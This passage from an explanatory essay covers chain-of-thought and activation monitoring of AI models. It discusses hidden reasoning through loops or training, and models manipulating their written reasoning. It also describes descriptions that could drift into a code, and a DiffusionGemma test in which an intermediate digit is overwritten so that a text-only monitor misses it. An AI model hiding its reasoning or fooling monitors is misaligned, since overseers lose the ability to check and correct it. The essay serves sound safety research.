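Redwood also proposes a measure that doesn't depend on the model's design. A company could test how much a new method raises a model's general capability score, and how much it raises that score when the model has to answer without writing any reasoning. In most past models, the two scores have risen together. If a method raised the second score far more than this pattern predicts, it would probably be adding hidden reasoning, through either loops or training. The company could give auditors the scores and keep the method secret. This test would catch hidden reasoning that measuring depth would miss, but only after the company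 had built the model.

### Reading activations instead

Some researchers doubt that any of this will preserve text monitoring for long. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its models are aligned, but says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise much of this communication, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. Models are also getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and at working without it. A limit on serial depth would affect only their ability to work without it, and only partly. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers who defined opaque serial depth, expects text monitoring to last about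 four more years, according to *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a summary of his views.

On this view, researchers should focus on reading activations. Anthropic published a tool for doing so in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that earlier tools produced complicated outputs that only specialists could interpret. A natural language autoencoder turns a set of activations into a written description, then tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The closer the match, the more of the information the description must contain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the tool to AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's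 training data.

A description can allow a good reconstruction without meaning what it appears to mean, because the training rewards any text from which the activations can be rebuilt. That text could gradually become a code. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood therefore don't count it as a readable point. If a model turned its activations into sentences and back at every step, they would measure its depth as if the sentences weren't there. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, which came out before the tool, said that interpretability methods might one day match or exceed readable text but didn't yet.

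DiffusionGemma is a more favourable case. Its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma model it is based on if the lists of numbers it passes between rounds are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. Engels and colleagues tested whether they are readable by reducing the lists to the few tokens they most resembled. When the researchers kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on maths, science and coding tests. Even in the first rounds, over 85% of those tokens were recognisable guesses at words in the final text or closely related words. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma despite writing shorter chains of thought.

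But understanding each state of a computation is easier than understanding how one state leads to the next. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving its answer before its reasoning. It first wrote 9, then wrote the reasoning and went back to change the answer to 8, which is correct. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that read only the finished text would miss the digit that the calculation depended on.

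These results depend on the model's design. DiffusionGemma's numbers are weighted averages of token embeddings, which keeps them close to words. Engels and colleagues warn that another architecture, or heavy training for correct results, could make a model's internal states much harder to read. So the tools that might replace readable text also work better when developers design models to be readable.

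For now, long reasoning is easier to follow in a model's text than in its activations. When a model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, the text gives the order of the steps and often the reason for each, while someone working from activations has to piece the argument together from thousands of separate snapshots. Activation tools are more useful for studying what a model can do within a single pass, such as deciding that it is being tested. Pachocki wants to combine the two by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals. Developers would still have to keep such monitors out of the training reward, or models might learn to fool them as well.

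### Who pays for restraint

A developer that gives up a more efficient design bears most of the cost itself, while any general improvement in safety also benefits its competitors' customers. Fortune (2026) reports that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. If looping cut costs by even a fifth, a company that refused to use it would have to charge more or earn less. Companies face a similar choice about model size, because OpenAI found that smaller models are easier to monitor at the same level of ability.

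If all the leading companies held back, none would lose ground to the others. *astra is hard to monitor* and Pachocki both warn of a race to the bottom if they don't. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), by two legal scholars, argues on grounds of accountability that AI systems must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. An agreement would depend on reliable checks on depth, because each company would have to trust that the others weren't secretly adding loops.

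Companies also have their own reasons to keep reasoning readable. They use chains of thought to find faults in training and to investigate incidents. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. A company that couldn't monitor its best model might have to delay the release, and a delay of a few months could outweigh what looping saves. This incentive is weaker for a company that would release the model anyway.

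How much developers would lose by holding back also depends on the design. Giving up a second or third loop might already mean a large loss. Giving up full feedback from token to token would matter little today except to developers who are short of training text, since a larger ordinary model gained about as much in experiments by Xiong and colleagues. Redwood notes that a company loses least by abandoning an architecture early in its research, before spending heavily to scale it up. An agreement not to use token-to-token feedback would therefore be easiest to reach now, while no leading company is known to depend on it.
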